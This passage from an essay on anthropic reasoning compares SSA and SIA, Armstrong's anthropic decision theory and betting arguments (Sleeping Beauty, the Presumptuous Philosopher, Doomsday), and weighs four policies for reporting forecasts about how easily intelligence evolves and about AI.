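Averaging also brings back the problem of the reference class, because we have to decide whose scores to average. Suppose we include every conscious animal and give those that make no forecast a score of zero. With the earlier figures, forecasters make up 10⁻⁸ of the class under Easy and 10⁻¹² under Hard, so the best report is 0.9999 again. *Anthropics and Fermi* proposes averaging only over *linked* estimates, those that have to match yours because the people making them reason as you do. This gives a good reason to exclude animals. But if only people with exactly your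 evidence are linked to you, the class is again too narrow for anyone to learn from the colour of his own beard.

### Anthropic decision theory

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2011) applies the same idea to choices in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. His theory doesn't use probabilities of being one observer or another. Agents use the probabilities an outsider would give each possible world, treat their choices as linked to those of everyone who reasons the same way, and choose whatever has the best expected result by their own values.

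In the main example, someone offers Sleeping Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. It costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys every time, she gets one coupon on heads and two on tails. If she cares about the total gain of all her awakenings, she expects ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound, as a user of SIA would. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, she expects ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should pay up to half a pound, as a user of SSA would.

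We can sell one forecaster in each civilisation the same kind of coupon, which pays £1 if Easy is true. Forecasters who care about the total gain of all civilisations should pay up to 99.99p, and those who care about the average gain should pay up to 50p.

People who care only about themselves are harder to classify. Armstrong imagines two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if a coin lands tails, but only one of them, equally likely to be either, exists if it lands heads. A Beauty who cares only about her own body loses nothing when Snow White exists on heads, so she pays up to two thirds. A Beauty who cares about whoever has her psychology counts Snow White's loss as her own, so she pays only up to half.

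The same ambiguity affects a forecaster who cares only about Earth. If "Earth" means this particular planet, then under Hard it would almost certainly have had no civilisation and nobody to buy the coupon, so the forecaster should pay 99.99p. If "Earth" means whichever planet the forecaster lives on, the right price is 50p. This restates the disagreement between Whitmire and Carter about whether Earth was a planet chosen in advance as a question about what the forecaster cares about.

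Armstrong uses the theory to explain why the Presumptuous Philosopher seems foolish. A philosopher who wants to maximise the total winnings of all philosophers in the same position should accept extreme odds on the larger universe, because if it is real, a vast number of them will win. Someone who cares only about a single win should bet at even odds, and neither has to claim special knowledge of physics.

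The Doomsday Argument gets similar treatment. Suppose, using Bostrom's figures, that there is a 95 per cent chance that 200 trillion people will ever live, and a 5 per cent chance that only 200 billion will. One coupon pays £1 if the larger number is reached, and another pays £1 on an unrelated event that is also 95 per cent likely. Someone who cares about average welfare divides each pound by the number of people who will ever live, so a pound is worth a thousand times more if the population stays small. The second coupon is then worth about 51 times as much as the first. This person bets as someone who accepts the Doomsday Argument would, without thinking doom any more likely than before.

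The theory can also handle some infinite universes, where SSA and SIA both break down, if there is a limit to how much the agents can value any outcome. Without such a limit, an agent who adds up gains over infinitely many civilisations faces the same undefined ratio as a user of SIA.

### Bets and beliefs

A simpler argument from betting seems to support SIA directly. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she thinks heads has a probability of one half, the bet looks fair. But if she always accepts, she wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails, because tails wakes her twice. If she thinks heads has a probability of one third, she demands $20 for heads, and then she breaks even on average.

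Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, doesn't rely on this argument, because it ignores what Beauty thinks about her other awakening. If she gives heads one half but realises that she will make the same choice twice on tails, she sees that tails would lose her $20 and refuses the bet. If she gives heads one third and also counts both choices, she overcorrects. She expects to lose $20 with probability two thirds, so she demands a $40 win on heads, as if the probability of heads were one fifth. Similarly, a user of SIA who also counted the linked choices of every civilisation would bet on Easy at 100 million to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1.

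The right bet therefore depends on both the belief and the decision theory. *Causal* decision theory counts only what your choice causes, while *evidential* decision theory also treats your choice as evidence of what people like you will choose. According to the forum post *Anthropics*, SIA can lead to the best decisions when combined with a causal theory, and so can SSA when combined with an evidential theory and the narrowest reference class. If two people with different beliefs make the same bets, we can't tell from the bets which belief is correct.

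Carlsmith also concludes that a person's bets need not match their beliefs. Beauty might demand $20 for heads because she is betting on behalf of two awakenings, and still expect to see heads half the time when she looks at the coin. People who ask how common intelligent life is usually want to know what the universe is like, and they can't learn that by choosing a good bet.

A commenter on *Anthropics and Fermi* makes the same objection using a penny. You can decide to treat the penny as 99 per cent likely to land heads and bet accordingly, but it will still land heads about half the time. The reply in the thread is that observations would correct any reasonable prior. That is true for a penny, which we can toss many times, but we can't rerun our own evolution and count the results.

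*Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* defends the opposite view. Saying that an event has a 10 per cent probability roughly means that I would expect to see such events about a tenth of the time. When there are several copies of me, "I" could mean one of them, all of them or some weighted average, so the probability has no definite value until we say what we care about. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* answers that such beliefs may not need support from betting, because basic principles of reasoning could justify them directly.

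Betting arguments usually show that someone with the wrong beliefs will lose money whatever happens. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* points out that this fails if you don't exist in one of the outcomes, because then there is nobody to lose the money. Armstrong avoids a related difficulty by assuming that it doesn't matter whether anyone existed beforehand who could have planned everyone's choices. Beauty can make such a plan on Sunday, but before life evolved there was nobody to make one for all civilisations. A user of SSA who thinks this matters can reject the assumption.

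The scoring and betting results are most useful to forecasters who know what their forecast is for, because they can choose between totals and averages without deciding which assumption is true. Someone who only wants to know whether intelligence evolves easily still has to weigh the arguments for SSA and SIA.

### Four policies

A forecaster could adopt SIA, which needs no reference class and leads to the same conclusion that the astronomer reaches by examining a randomly chosen planet with life. But research in biology would then hardly affect the forecast, and SIA has no clear meaning if the universe is infinite.

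A forecaster who adopts SSA with a narrow reference class can give biologists' findings about how easily intelligence evolves their full weight, but has to defend that class and use the same rule for other questions. This matters especially in forecasting AI, because people often want to know the chance of human extinction as well as the date of a new technology, and applying SSA with the same reference class to extinction leads to the Doomsday Argument.

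Averaging produces a single number and gives weight to both assumptions. It is the best policy for someone who has to decide now and can put a probability on SIA. However, that probability is hard to justify, and the result depends heavily on it. If the biologist in the first table raised her credence in SIA from 10 to 90 per cent, her probability for Hard would fall from 0.89 to 0.11. If she reported only a figure of 0.5, readers could not tell that neither assumption alone gives her anything close to it.

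The remaining option is to report the results under both assumptions and base the forecast, as far as possible, on evidence that is equally strong under either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports results for a model of expanding civilisations under SSA, SIA and a decision-theoretic approach. Reporting results this way lets readers see how much they depend on the assumption, and readers who firmly hold one view can use the result that matches it.

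This policy works well when there is plenty of shared evidence, as in the illustrative AI forecast, where progress in AI made the two results nearly equal. It works less well for the history of life, because even the fossil dates have different implications under the two assumptions. If the two results still differ widely, as they did for the forecaster who began 99 per cent sure that good algorithms are rare, anyone who has to act on them still needs to average them or choose one.

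For AI forecasts, reporting the results under both assumptions is the best of the four options as long as the results are close, because the forecaster then doesn't need a probability for SIA. When they are far apart, the most honest way to get one number is to average them and state the credence in SIA.

Shulman and Bostrom also recommend considering the results of both assumptions while the question remains open. They conclude that the second step of the evolutionary argument, that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, remains tenable under either. SIA supports it strongly, while they describe the results under SSA as mixed, with "perhaps moderate support".

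The moderate support comes from the repeated evolution of clever animals and from the limit on recent hard steps. But Shulman and Bostrom find that, without SIA, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. A forecaster who gives SSA substantial weight therefore can't treat the second step as established.
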